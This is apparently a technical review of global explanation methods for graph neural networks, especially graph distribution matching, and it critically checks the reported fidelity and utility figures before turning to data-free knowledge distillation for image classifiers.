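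A *graph neural network* (GNN) repeatedly updates each node's features by mixing in those of its neighbours. One layer of the widely used graph convolutional network computes

$$X' = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}XW\right)$$

The identity matrix $I$ makes every node its own neighbour, the diagonal matrix $D$ contains each node's number of neighbours, $W$ holds learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

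The nitro group, which is more common in mutagenic compounds than in harmless ones, illustrates what a layer does. It is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens and to the rest of the molecule, here a carbon ring. With each atom counted as its own neighbour, the nitrogen has four neighbours, each oxygen has two and the ring carbon has four. The formula weights each pair of neighbours by one over the square root of the product of their neighbour counts. Before multiplication by $W$, the nitrogen's new features are therefore 0.25 nitrogen, 0.71 oxygen and 0.25 carbon. The nitrogen of an amino group on the same ring has only itself and one carbon as neighbours, so its new features are 0.50 nitrogen, 0.35 carbon and no oxygen. One layer is enough to distinguish the two groups, and after three layers an atom's features depend on all atoms within three bonds.

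The network then averages the features of all nodes into one vector, the graph's *embedding*, and a final classifier turns the embedding into a score for each class.

### Searching for the most probable graph

Global explainers for graph classifiers usually look for a graph that the finished model $f$ assigns to class $c$ with the highest possible probability:

$$G^* = \arg\max_G P(f(G)=c)$$

For image classifiers, one can start from random pixels and use gradients to adjust each one. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) give three reasons in *XGNN* why this fails for graphs. An adjacency matrix of zeros and ones has no gradient. A blurred graph means nothing to a viewer, although a blurred picture may still show a recognisable pattern. The result may also break the rules of chemistry, for example by giving an atom more bonds than its valency allows.

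XGNN avoids gradients on the graph by adding one edge at a time. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The search usually starts from a single carbon atom. A second GNN, the generator, outputs probabilities for the next edge, which may join two existing atoms or attach a new one. With $\ell$ classes, the reward for the resulting graph $G_{t+1}$ is

$$R_t = P(f(G_{t+1})=c) - \tfrac{1}{\ell} + \lambda_1 \bar{R}_{\text{final}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

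If the target model gives a partial compound an 80% probability of being mutagenic, the first two terms come to 0.3. XGNN computes $\bar{R}_{\text{final}}$ by completing the partial graph ten times and averaging the same quantity over the finished graphs, so an edge can still earn a reward if its benefit appears only later. $R_{\text{rules}}$ is negative if the graph breaks a rule such as valency. XGNN undoes any edge whose total reward is negative.

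On MUTAG, Yuan and colleagues obtained graphs with carbon rings and nitro groups for the mutagenic class, and graphs with chlorine, bromine and fluorine for the harmless class. With other starting atoms, the search also produced graphs containing chlorine that the model classified as mutagenic, so the presence of chlorine in the harmless graphs doesn't establish that the model associates it with harmlessness. A graph with a high probability shows one combination of atoms that the model assigns to the class, but not which of its parts matter. Yuan and colleagues suggest using such graphs to retrain and improve the target model, but they don't try it.

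At the end of 2020, the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) could find no other global method for GNNs. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, then replaced the step-by-step search with a probability for every possible edge and every node type. Gradients adjust these probabilities to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{G}\left[s_c(G) + \mu \cos\left(e(G), \bar{e}_c\right)\right]$$

where $s_c(G)$ is the target model's raw score for class $c$, $e(G)$ is the graph's embedding and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average embedding of the training graphs in that class. Further terms keep the graph small and connected. The cosine term is there to keep the result realistic without hand-written chemical rules. When Wang and Shen removed it, the graphs for the mutagenic class reached much higher scores but no longer contained a single nitro group. With the term in place, their example for this class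 has five nitro groups. A higher class score can therefore lead away from anything in the data, which is one reason to doubt that the most probable graph would make good training material.

Wang and Shen also checked one of their explanations without retraining anything. They had trained a classifier to recognise small coloured patterns inside larger graphs with 99.6% accuracy, but the graph generated for a pattern called House-X did not match the real one. From that graph they guessed that the classifier was using a simpler rule about the colours and numbers of neighbours. They then drew eight false patterns that satisfied the rule and attached each to 5,000 graphs. Depending on the pattern, the classifier labelled between 55% and 88% of these graphs as House-X. The explanation had helped them predict errors that a standard accuracy test would miss.

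### Combining patterns into formulas

A single graph cannot express a rule such as "a house and a grid, or a house and a wheel". Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) designed GLGExplainer for such rules in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*. It first runs a local explainer on every graph in the dataset to score each edge's importance to the prediction. It then removes the low-scoring edges, leaving connected fragments. A second GNN converts the fragments into vectors, and training groups these vectors around a few centres, called *concepts*. Finally, a small network learns to reproduce the target model's prediction from the concepts present in a graph, in a form that translates directly into a logical formula.

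One dataset used to test GLGExplainer consists of random graphs with attached houses, grids and wheels. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes, and to class 0 otherwise. The target model wrongly placed every training graph with all three shapes in class 1. GLGExplainer's formula also placed these graphs in class 1, so it described the model's rule rather than the rule behind the labels.

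On test graphs from this dataset, the small network agreed with the target model 96% of the time. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, they agreed 81% of the time, and the formula amounted to "mutagenic if it contains a nitro group". In both cases, the surrogate depends on the target model for its input, because GLGExplainer needs a local explanation of the target model's prediction for a graph before it can classify that graph.

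### Later methods

Yue, Qu and Gan (2025), in *GIN-Graph*, return to the single high-probability graph but try to make it look real. They show two graphs that a MUTAG classifier assigns to the harmless class with nearly 100% probability, and whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the class average. One has bonds between almost every pair of atoms, and the other is a plain chain. Both would score very well on GNNInterpreter's objective, even though a chemist would learn nothing from them.

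GIN-Graph uses a generative adversarial network. A generator turns random numbers into graphs, and a discriminator scores how closely a graph resembles real examples of the class. The generator's training minimises

$$L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda L_c(f(\hat{g}), c)$$

where $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is low when the discriminator finds the generated graph $\hat{g}$ realistic, and $L_c$ is low when the target model assigns it to class $c$.

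Yue and colleagues grade each class-level graph with a validation score $v = \sqrt[3]{s\,p\,d}$, where $s$ is the similarity of the graph's embedding to the class's average embedding and $p$ is the class probability. The factor $d = \exp(-(x-m)^2/2q^2)$ compares the graph's ratio of edges to nodes, $x$, with the mean $m$ and standard deviation $q$ of that ratio in the class. For harmless MUTAG compounds, $m$ is 1.12 and $q$ is 0.044. A chain of ten atoms has nine bonds, so its ratio is 0.9, which is five standard deviations below the mean. Even with $s = 0.9$ and $p = 1$, its validation score is about 0.015.

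For the mutagenic class, the 100 best graphs from GIN-Graph average 0.876 on this score, against 0.417 for GNNInterpreter. The score favours methods that imitate real graphs, and it doesn't measure what a model could learn from the generated graphs. GIN-Graph's evaluation doesn't include a retraining test.

Other recent work takes different approaches. *LogicXGNN* (2025) extracts logical rules and warns that such rules can match the target model's predictions while being trivial or chemically invalid. *GnnXemplar* (2025) describes classes of nodes in ordinary language and includes a user study in which participants compare these descriptions with pictures of subgraphs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen and Ni, 2025) does train a surrogate on graphs whose edges carry weights from explanations, but it does so to obtain better local explanations, not to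 test whether a class-level summary is enough.

### Graph distribution matching

The method that Nian and colleagues proposed together with their retraining test is called *graph distribution matching* (GDM). It builds the synthetic graphs while the target model trains. The synthetic graphs for each class begin as random pieces of real training graphs, and every training step then does the following:

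1. Draw a batch of real graphs and a batch of synthetic graphs from each class.
2. Compute the embeddings of both batches with the model as it stands at this step.
3. Change the synthetic graphs slightly so that their average embedding moves closer to that of the real graphs.
4. Update the model in the ordinary way, using only the real graphs and their labels.

The synthetic graphs never influence the model, so one can add GDM to an existing training program without changing what the model learns.

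Let $\mathcal{G}_c$ be the real graphs of class $c$, $\mathcal{S}_c$ the synthetic ones, and $e_t$ the function that computes embeddings at step $t$. The matching loss is

$$L_{\text{match}} = \left\| \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_c|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}_c} e_t(G) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_c|}\sum_{S\in\mathcal{S}_c} e_t(S) \right\|^2$$

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that three mutagenic compounds have the embeddings $(4,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,2)$, with average $(3,2)$. Two synthetic graphs have the embeddings $(1,2)$ and $(3,0)$, with average $(2,1)$. The loss is

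$$(3-2)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 2$$

and its gradient pushes both synthetic embeddings in the direction $(1,1)$. If GDM could find atoms and bonds that moved each of them by exactly that much, they would land on $(2,3)$ and $(4,1)$ and the loss would be zero.

The loss would also be zero if the synthetic graphs had the embeddings $(1,2)$ and $(5,2)$, which resemble none of the real compounds. Suppose the final classifier chooses "mutagenic" whenever the first number is above 1.5. It then classifies all three real compounds correctly but misclassifies one of the two synthetic graphs, so the predictive accuracy is only 50% despite the perfect match. With a linear final classifier, equal average embeddings guarantee equal average class scores, but they guarantee nothing about individual graphs or how much the graphs in a class vary.

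The embeddings of the same graphs change as the model trains. At a later step, the three real compounds might have an average embedding of $(6,1)$. The synthetic graphs that matched them earlier might now have embeddings $(3,2)$ and $(6,1)$, with average $(4.5, 1.5)$. The loss is then $1.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 2.5$, and GDM adjusts the synthetic graphs again. The aim is a set of graphs with a low average loss over the whole of training.

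Nian and colleagues derive this loss from the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a statistical distance between two distributions. Computing that distance requires searching a large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between the two distributions. GDM skips the search and uses the model's current embedding function, so differences between real and synthetic graphs that don't affect the average embedding at that step don't affect the loss.

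Matching embeddings may also favour whole graphs over the pattern the classifier depends on. Yue and colleagues found that removing the coloured patterns from the graphs in one synthetic dataset reduced the classifier's accuracy from over 99% to almost zero. Yet the embeddings of the patterns alone were far from those of the graphs that contained them. A method that matches the average embedding of a class is therefore unlikely to produce the pattern alone, even if the classifier depends on nothing else.

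### Making edges adjustable

GDM solves the problem of discrete edges in nearly the same way as GNNInterpreter. It stores a number $\Omega_{ij}$ for each pair of nodes, and $\sigma(\Omega_{ij})$ is the probability of an edge between them, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. To obtain an edge that gradients can adjust, it draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$A_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\Omega_{ij} + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

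When $\Omega_{ij} = -1$, the edge has a probability of 27%. With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives an edge strength of 0.27, and a draw of $u = 0.9$ gives 0.77. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same draws give values very close to 0 and 1. A low temperature produces almost discrete edges, while the formula remains smooth in $\Omega_{ij}$.

The paper restricts $\Omega$ to values between 0 and 1, which would make every possible edge at least 50% likely. In an average MUTAG compound, only about 13% of atom pairs share a bond, so this range is probably a mistake.

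Two further terms keep the graphs plausible. The sparsity term compares each synthetic graph's average edge probability $\rho(S)$ with the average $\rho_0$ over all synthetic graphs at the start, when they are still pieces of real graphs:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{S} \max(\rho(S) - \rho_0,\, 0)$$

If $\rho_0$ is 13%, a graph at 25% gets a penalty of 0.12. Nian and colleagues also want to prevent graphs with too few edges, but this formula does not penalize a graph at 5%.

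The feature term prevents common node types from crowding out rare ones. For each class it compares the average composition of the real graphs, $\bar{x}_{\mathcal{G}_c}$, with that of the synthetic ones:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \left\|\bar{x}_{\mathcal{G}_c} - \bar{x}_{\mathcal{S}_c}\right\|^2$$

If the real compounds average 70% carbon, 10% nitrogen and 20% oxygen, synthetic graphs made only of carbon have a loss of $0.3^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.14$. Nian and colleagues use this term only for MUTAG. The complete objective is to minimise $L_{\text{match}} + \alpha L_{\text{feat}} + \beta L_{\text{sparse}}$, summed over the classes and averaged over the training steps.

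In GDM, Nian and colleagues also regularly restart the model from new random weights while continuing to adjust the same synthetic graphs, so that the graphs will work for many starting points. The restarts should help in a retraining test, where the surrogate needs different starting weights from the target model. But the graphs then summarise what several networks learned from the same data, which weakens the claim that they explain one particular target model. Each restart also adds a training run that the developer would not otherwise need.

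### What each method can see

| Method | Access to the model | Data and outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| XGNN | Finished model | Node types and validity rules |
| GNNInterpreter | Finished model | Average embedding of each class's training graphs |
| GLGExplainer | Finished model | A dataset with a local explanation for every graph |
| GIN-Graph | Finished model | Real graphs of each class |
| GDM | Model at every step of several training runs | All training graphs with their labels |

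Among the explainers that preceded GDM, XGNN inspects only the finished model, while GNNInterpreter and GLGExplainer also use the dataset. Nian and colleagues describe these earlier explainers as limited to the finished model, which is inaccurate for the latter two. GDM adds access to the course of training.

The other methods all reward agreement with the target model's predictions in some way, but GDM's loss doesn't use predictions. GDM sorts the training graphs by their true labels and uses the model only to compute embeddings. The feature term doesn't use the model and copies a statistic of the training data. GDM's output is therefore best understood as a summary of the data as the model represents them.

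Nian and colleagues defend this from the developer's point of view. A developer wants to know which patterns dominated training, and already has the data and every intermediate state of the model, so has no reason to ignore them. Nian and colleagues add that users can check whether the patterns in the published graphs suit their purpose, and concede that a single summary of the whole training run cannot show when the model learned a pattern.

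They recommend publishing the graphs in place of the training data, but don't test how much of that data someone could recover from them. This is worth testing because every synthetic graph begins as a piece of a real one. Recovery hardly matters for MUTAG, whose compounds are public, but it could matter for a company's unpublished molecules.

### Explanation or dataset distillation

GDM's matching loss comes from a method by Bo Zhao and Hakan Bilen for distilling image datasets. Its adjustable edges and sparsity term follow earlier work on condensing graph datasets, whose first author, Wei Jin, also co-wrote the GDM paper. GDM could therefore be seen as dataset distillation under another name. Nian and colleagues accept that the techniques can be the same but argue that the aims differ. They say distillation aims for performance, whereas a global explanation should faithfully identify the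 patterns that dominate the target model's behaviour.

The difference is real, but it would be more convincing if the loss reflected it. Suppose a target model classifies every compound with chlorine as harmless, although some of them cause mutations. A faithful explanation should lead the surrogate to repeat this error, while a good distilled dataset should help it avoid the error. GDM uses the true labels, so it groups the mutagenic chlorine compounds with the other mutagenic ones, and its loss does not reward preserving the error. The error could still affect the synthetic graphs indirectly. If the model gives these compounds embeddings similar to those of harmless ones, they pull the average for the mutagenic class, and with it the synthetic graphs, towards the harmless class.

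## What happened when graph classifiers were retrained on explanations

GDM summarises the training data as represented by a series of networks. Nian and colleagues ran retraining tests on six datasets to find out whether such a summary is enough to train a similar classifier.

| Dataset | Graphs | Classes | Target model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 2 | 88.63% |
| Shape | 100 | 4 | 100% |
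| BA-Motif | 1,000 | 2 | 100% |
| BA-LRP | 20,000 | 2 | 97.95% |
| Graph-Twitter | 4,998 | 3 | 61.40% |
| Graph-SST5 | 8,544 | 5 | 44.39% |

The Shape dataset contains graphs shaped like lollipops, wheels, grids and stars. BA-Motif and BA-LRP use Barabási–Albert graphs, random networks in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many connections. Half the graphs in BA-Motif have a small house-shaped group of nodes attached, and the other half have a ring of five nodes. In BA-LRP, the connections concentrate on a few nodes in one class and spread more evenly in the other. The last two datasets contain short texts, sorted by sentiment or rating. Each text is a graph whose nodes carry word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning.

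The target model is a graph convolutional network with three layers of 256 units. The surrogate has the same architecture and trains from scratch on 1, 5 or 10 graphs per class, except on the text datasets, where it trains on 10, 50 or 100. Nian and colleagues compare GDM with GNNInterpreter and with randomly chosen training graphs. They run XGNN only on MUTAG because XGNN needs hand-written chemical rules.

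### Fidelity and utility

With ten graphs per class on MUTAG, GDM's surrogates reach a fidelity of 94.73% and a utility of 82.45%, compared with 89.47% and 68.40% for XGNN's. The table gives the results for BA-LRP and Graph-SST5 in percent.

| Dataset and graphs per class | Fidelity: GDM | GNNInterpreter | Random | Utility: GDM | GNNInterpreter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-LRP, 1 | 64.72 | 49.52 | 51.12 | 71.56 | 54.11 | 77.48 |
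| BA-LRP, 5 | 85.50 | 79.01 | 49.87 | 91.60 | 59.21 | 77.76 |
| BA-LRP, 10 | 95.50 | 56.97 | 52.38 | 94.90 | 66.40 | 88.38 |
| Graph-SST5, 10 | 36.62 | 28.06 | 29.33 | 35.72 | 25.49 | 24.90 |
| Graph-SST5, 50 | 37.64 | 35.96 | 37.83 | 43.81 | 31.47 | 23.15 |
| Graph-SST5, 100 | 42.05 | 41.04 | 41.87 | 44.43 | 32.01 | 25.26 |

On BA-LRP, a classifier trained on twenty synthetic graphs does nearly as well as one trained on about 17,000 real graphs. But with one graph per class, a randomly chosen real graph gives higher utility than GDM's graph. The same is true on MUTAG with five graphs per class, where utility is 80.70% with random real graphs and 77.19% with GDM's.

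The Graph-SST5 results show why utility alone is a poor measure of resemblance. With 100 graphs per class, GDM's surrogate is as accurate as the target model, but the two give the same rating to only 42.05% of the reviews. They would agree on about 27% if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the four wrong ratings, so there is some resemblance. But surrogates trained on random reviews agree with the target model just as often, and with 50 graphs per class they agree slightly more often than GDM's. GDM's graphs are clearly better training material for the task, but they don't make the surrogate behave more like the target model.

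GDM also does well on predictive accuracy, which involves no retraining. The target model assigns more than 90% of GDM's graphs to the intended class on every dataset except MUTAG, where it assigns 82.67%, compared with 70.00% for GNNInterpreter and 71.00% for XGNN. The score on Shape is 100%, which is hard to reconcile with Nian and colleagues' remark that the synthetic wheels and stars look alike and that target models cannot always tell them apart. Their evidence that people can understand the graphs consists of pictures and their own interpretation of them.

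### Other explanations that retrain well

Some of the strongest competitors appear only in the appendix. For one of them, a logistic regression, Nian and colleagues sort each graph's nodes by number of neighbours, so that a given position means roughly the same thing in every graph, and turn the resulting matrix of connections into one long row of features. They use the edges with the largest weights as the explanation.

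| Dataset | Utility of the top edges | Accuracy of the full logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 93.33% | 96.66% |
| Shape, BA-Motif and BA-LRP | 100% | 100% |
| Graph-Twitter | 42.10% | 52.06% |
| Graph-SST5 | 22.68% | 27.45% |

On the first four datasets, the top edges do at least as well as both GDM and the graph network it is supposed to explain, and they beat both on MUTAG and BA-LRP. Nian and colleagues conclude that the method works on simple datasets but not on sophisticated ones. They are probably right about the synthetic datasets, but that simplicity makes them a weak test. If a linear model can solve a dataset perfectly from a list of connections, a surrogate can score highly without learning anything specific to the target model. The results on the text datasets are poor because the features describe only how the words connect, not which words they are.

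On MUTAG, GLGExplainer's graphs reach a utility of 92.54% when they represent one concept and 100% when they represent five or ten, while GDM's best result is 82.45%. On Shape, GLGExplainer does worse with more concepts. Its utility is 93.33% with one concept, 71.12% with five and 73.54% with ten. Nian and colleagues call the results promising and suggest combining the two methods.

They also train surrogates on local explanations of training graphs, using 100 per class for the text datasets and 10 for the others. GNNExplainer, which looks for a small part of a graph that preserves its prediction, almost matches GDM on Graph-SST5 (43.00% against 44.43%) and Graph-Twitter (58.12% against 59.51%). On BA-LRP it reaches only 58.65%, against GDM's 94.90%. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, reaches 89.20% on MUTAG, again more than GDM, but scores close to chance on BA-Motif and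 BA-LRP.

The arithmetic of the MUTAG figures shows that they may not be comparable with each other. Taken at face value, they indicate that GDM is far from the best source of training graphs on that dataset.

### How many test graphs there were

The stated 15% split would give about 28 test compounds for MUTAG, but GDM's and XGNN's scores fit a test set of 19. GDM's surrogates score 94.73% with no spread over five runs, so every run must have had the same number of matches. No whole number of matches out of 28 gives 94.73%, but 18 out of 19 does. XGNN's 89.47% is 17 out of 19.

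The other small datasets also suggest that Nian and colleagues used 10% of each dataset for testing, not 15%. Shape's results for GDM are consistent with a test set of 10 graphs, and nearly all the BA-Motif fidelities are consistent with one of 100. The smaller split is harmless in itself, but it means that each compound changes fidelity on MUTAG by 5.3 points and each graph changes it on Shape by 10 points. GDM and XGNN differ by only one compound on MUTAG. An exact 95% confidence interval for 18 matches out of 19 runs from 74% to almost 100%, so the test cannot show which of the two methods is better.

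The paper defines fidelity in two ways, as agreement and as cosine similarity. The tables must show agreement, because their values are multiples of one nineteenth and cosine similarities would not be expected to be. The plot of fidelity during training shows cosine similarity, so its values are not comparable with those in the tables.

The logistic regression results of 93.33% and 96.66% equal 28 and 29 out of 30, so they probably come from a different test set. GLGExplainer's result on MUTAG probably does too. A surrogate with 100% utility must have a fidelity equal to the target model's accuracy, 88.63%, but the reported figure is 74.78% with no spread, and no whole number out of 19 or 28 gives that percentage. GLGExplainer's original tests used Mutagenicity, a much larger set of molecules, so a mix-up between the two datasets could explain the discrepancy.

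### Fidelity and utility that cannot both be right

On the Shape dataset, the target model makes no errors, so fidelity and utility must be equal. But for GDM with one graph per class, Nian and colleagues report a fidelity of 32.00% and a utility of 93.33%. The fidelity figure is consistent with 16 matches in 50 predictions, and the utility figure with 28 correct answers in 30.

The problem recurs in the main results. The bounds linking the two measures also hold for averages over several runs, so they can be used to check every row. The four datasets with an accurate target model have 36 pairs of fidelity and utility, counting GDM, GNNInterpreter and the random graphs. Only six of these pairs are possible if both figures come from the same models and test graphs. XGNN's pair on MUTAG is impossible too, because a surrogate with a utility of 68.40% could agree with this target model on at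 most 79.77% of the compounds. For the two text datasets, the target models are so inaccurate that the bounds rule out almost nothing.

The paper's history suggests an innocent cause. A first version by Nian, Jin and Lin (2023), *In-Process Global Interpretation for Graph Learning via Distribution Matching*, reports utility but not agreement between surrogate and target model, and uses "fidelity" to mean predictive accuracy. It already contains all of GDM's utility figures from the published paper. The MUTAG utilities fit three runs on 19 compounds, whereas almost all the fidelities fit five runs. The team seems to have kept the old utility results and measured fidelity later in separate runs, perhaps with new target models and a new selection of test graphs.

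Separate runs could explain much of the mismatch between utility and fidelity on Shape and MUTAG, where a different draw of 10 or 19 test graphs can change a result considerably. They don't explain the mismatch on BA-LRP, which has thousands of test graphs. On that dataset, surrogates trained on ten random graphs per class had a utility of 88.38%, with a spread of 1.40 points, but their fidelity of 52.38% implies that the surrogates in the later runs were at most 54.43% accurate. New random seeds would hardly lower accuracy by 34 points, so either something else changed, such as the length of training, or one set of runs contains a mistake.

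Other figures also conflict. GDM's fidelity on Shape with ten graphs per class is 84.00% in the main results but 64.00% in the ablation study. Both have a spread of 8.00, so one digit may be a typo. On MUTAG, GDM's fidelity is 94.73% in the main results, but it is at most 78.95% when Nian and colleagues try six weights for the term that matches the mix of atom types. The 94.73% may come from a different set of synthetic graphs, but if 78.95% is more typical, XGNN has higher fidelity than GDM.

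A more serious problem with the GNNInterpreter comparison is that the published utility figures probably don't measure GNNInterpreter, which uses only the finished model. The 2023 version includes a variant called GDM-label, which matches the model's output probabilities instead of its embeddings. All 18 of its utility results, including means and spreads, are identical to those the published paper gives for GNNInterpreter. Nian and colleagues say that GNNInterpreter's code was unavailable and that they wrote their own implementation. They may have regarded the label-matching variant as close enough, or put the wrong column into the table.

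At least one of its fidelity figures is doubtful too. The 79.01% for BA-Motif with ten graphs per class (spread 1.34) also appears for BA-LRP with five graphs per class (spread 1.35). It is the only BA-Motif fidelity that doesn't fit an average of five runs on 100 test graphs, so a copying error is likely. The BA-Motif fidelity with five graphs per class is 83.4%, so the gap between GNNInterpreter's perfect predictive accuracy and its fidelity doesn't depend on the doubtful figure.

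As of October 2026, there seems to be no published replication or correction of these experiments.

### How much better than random graphs

When the target model is almost perfect, one can use the utilities to calculate what the fidelities should have been, without relying on the reported values. With ten graphs per class, this gives the following percentages.

| Dataset | Reported fidelity: GDM | Random | Fidelity implied by utility: GDM | Random |
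|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 84.00 | 48.00 | 100.00 | 87.36 |
| BA-Motif | 91.60 | 50.60 | 98.00 | 84.33 |
| BA-LRP | 95.50 | 52.38 | 92.85 to 96.95 | 86.33 to 90.43 |

GDM still has higher fidelity than random graphs on all three datasets, and its fidelity on Shape and BA-Motif is higher than reported. But random graphs also do far better than reported, so GDM's advantage over them shrinks from 41 points to 14 on BA-Motif, and from 43 to between 2 and 11 on BA-LRP.

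This correction relies on the older utility results, which could also contain errors but are more plausible than the reported fidelities. A surrogate trained on twenty random BA-LRP graphs should learn something about a task that logistic regression solves perfectly, and a fidelity of 52.38% would mean it learned almost nothing. The utilities also rise as the number of random graphs grows, whereas the reported fidelity on BA-Motif falls from 67.60% with one random graph per class to 50.60% with ten.

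The most trustworthy positive result is on BA-LRP with ten graphs per class, because the test set is large and GDM's fidelity and utility are compatible. On the text datasets, also with ten graphs per class, GDM's utility exceeds that of random graphs by 4 points for Graph-Twitter and 11 for Graph-SST5. Fidelity on these datasets can't be established from the models' accuracies, because two models with accuracies around 60% or 44% can agree on almost any share of the inputs.

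### Whether the training history matters

Nian and colleagues argue that GDM works because it follows the target model throughout training. To test this, they build graphs from only the model's first state or only its last. The 2023 version also measures the utility of graphs from the last state. The results below are percentages, with ten graphs per class.

| Dataset | Fidelity: all states | Last state only | Utility: all states | Last state only |
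|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 94.73 | 56.84 | 82.45 | 73.68 |
| Shape | 64.00 | 60.00 | 100.00 | 70.00 |
| BA-Motif | 91.60 | 46.40 | 98.00 | 89.33 |
| BA-LRP | 95.50 | 49.95 | 94.90 | 93.26 |
| Graph-Twitter | 58.13 | 28.61 | 56.43 | 41.69 |
| Graph-SST5 | 36.62 | 27.19 | 35.72 | 29.03 |

With the last training state alone, fidelity on BA-Motif is 46.40%, which is below guessing, while utility is 89.33%. The two measures should be equal on this dataset. The fidelity runs show the same kind of collapse here as with random graphs. Utility is higher with the full training history on all six datasets, by amounts ranging from 1.6 points on BA-LRP to 30 points on Shape, where the test set has only ten graphs.

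A third variant uses the same saved states as GDM but ignores their order. Its fidelity is 87.37% on MUTAG but 51.40% on BA-Motif. Nian and colleagues suggest that mixing the states this way preserves misleading patterns that the model would have discarded during training. That may be true, but random graphs also look useless in the fidelity runs that produced the BA-Motif figure.

The most revealing experiment is in the appendix of the 2023 version but not in the published tables. Nian, Jin and Lin built synthetic graphs using untrained networks. They drew new random weights at regular intervals and matched the embeddings under those weights. With ten graphs per class, the surrogates' utility was as follows.

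| Dataset | GDM with training | GDM with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 82.45% | 85.96% |
| Shape | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| BA-Motif | 98.00% | 100.00% |
| BA-LRP | 94.90% | 93.53% |

On Graph-Twitter with 100 graphs per class, the untrained networks reached 58.35%, compared with 59.51% for ordinary GDM. The team was surprised that this worked so well, and they connect it to earlier findings that random networks already place inputs of the same class close together.

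An untrained network has learned nothing about molecules or houses, so graphs built with it cannot explain what a target model learned. If those graphs train a surrogate just as well, the information must come from the real graphs and their labels. A high score in these retraining tests is therefore evidence that GDM summarises the data well, but not that it has captured anything specific to the target model. Nian, Jin and Lin did not measure how often the surrogates from untrained networks agreed with a target model. This gap hardly matters on Shape and BA-Motif, because a surrogate with 100% utility must match a target model that makes no errors.

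One could distinguish the two interpretations by training a target model on partly wrong labels and checking whether a surrogate trained on GDM's graphs repeats the target's errors more often than one trained on graphs from an untrained network. None of the six datasets provides a clean test of this kind.

### Retraining on what the explanation leaves out

*GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of local explanation methods for graph networks, tests seven methods meant to find the part of a graph responsible for a prediction. For each method, it trains one network only on the parts that the explanations keep and, as a control, another only on what is left after removing them. Each network's score is its accuracy divided by that of the original network.

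In most cases, accuracy rose as the explanations included more edges. It also stayed high for networks trained on the edges left after those ranked most important were removed. Either the explanations missed much of what mattered or the graphs contained several cues to the same class. If there are several cues, a surrogate can be accurate while using a different cue from the target model, and its accuracy won't show the difference. For class-level graphs, an equivalent control would be to remove the supposed pattern, such as every nitro group, from the synthetic molecules and retrain. If the surrogate did just as well, the pattern would not be the reason the explanation worked as training data.

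## Training image classifiers on synthetic class images

In the graph experiments, the surrogate's information about the classes could have come from the target model or from the training data. These two sources are easier to separate in research on images, because some methods build images from a trained model alone, while others condense its training data. In both cases, a trained network often also labels the images, so a student can learn information from the labels that the images don't contain.

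### Images from the trained model alone

*Activation maximisation* is the image counterpart of the search for the most probable graph. It usually starts from random pixels and uses gradients to find the image $\hat{x}$ that minimises

$$L(f(\hat{x}), c) + R(\hat{x})$$

The first term is low when the classifier $f$ gives the chosen class $c$ a high probability, and $R$ penalises implausible images. In DeepDream, the best-known version, $R$ penalises very large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

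Researchers first used such images to see what a network had learned. In ordinary knowledge distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's class probabilities on real images. *Data-free knowledge distillation* instead trains the student on synthetic images made from the teacher. This is in effect a retraining test with the teacher as target model and the student as surrogate, although the method is usually used to obtain a smaller network when the training data are private or too large to share.

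The student trains on soft labels, which are often softened further by dividing the teacher's scores by a number called the *temperature* before converting them to probabilities. If the teacher scores an image 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for plane, the probabilities at temperature 1 are about 88%, 12% and under 1%. At temperature 5 they are 49%, 33% and 18%. The student learns from this one image that the cat looks more like a dog than a plane.

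An image optimised for a single class, called a *class impression*, loses most of the information about how similar the classes are, because the teacher is nearly certain about it. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, therefore choose the labels first. They measure the similarity of two classes by the cosine between their weight vectors in the teacher's last layer. They then draw random probability vectors that reflect these similarities, so a vector for "cat" is more likely to give some probability to "dog" than to "plane". For each vector, they adjust random noise until the teacher's output matches it. The student trains on the resulting images, called *data impressions*, using only the teacher's soft labels.

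Nayak and colleagues report that student networks trained on the impressions are competitive with those distilled on real data. Yet most of the impressions look nothing like the original photographs, and only some of those with confident labels show a recognisable bird or car. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) uses the same images for other tasks that normally need the training data, such as teaching a network new classes.

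### What the stored statistics add

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, found another source of information inside the teacher. Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the output of each filter to a standard range. To do this after training, the network keeps a running mean and variance for every filter, computed from the training images. Their method, DeepInversion, adds a penalty when a batch of synthetic images produces different statistics:

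$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_{l}\left\|\mu_l(\hat{x})-\mu_l^{\text{stored}}\right\| + \sum_{l}\left\|\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})-\sigma_l^{2,\,\text{stored}}\right\|$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances of the filter outputs in layer $l$. If a filter for fur-like texture had an average output of 0.4 in training but reaches 2.1 on the synthetic batch, the penalty pushes the batch towards less of that texture.

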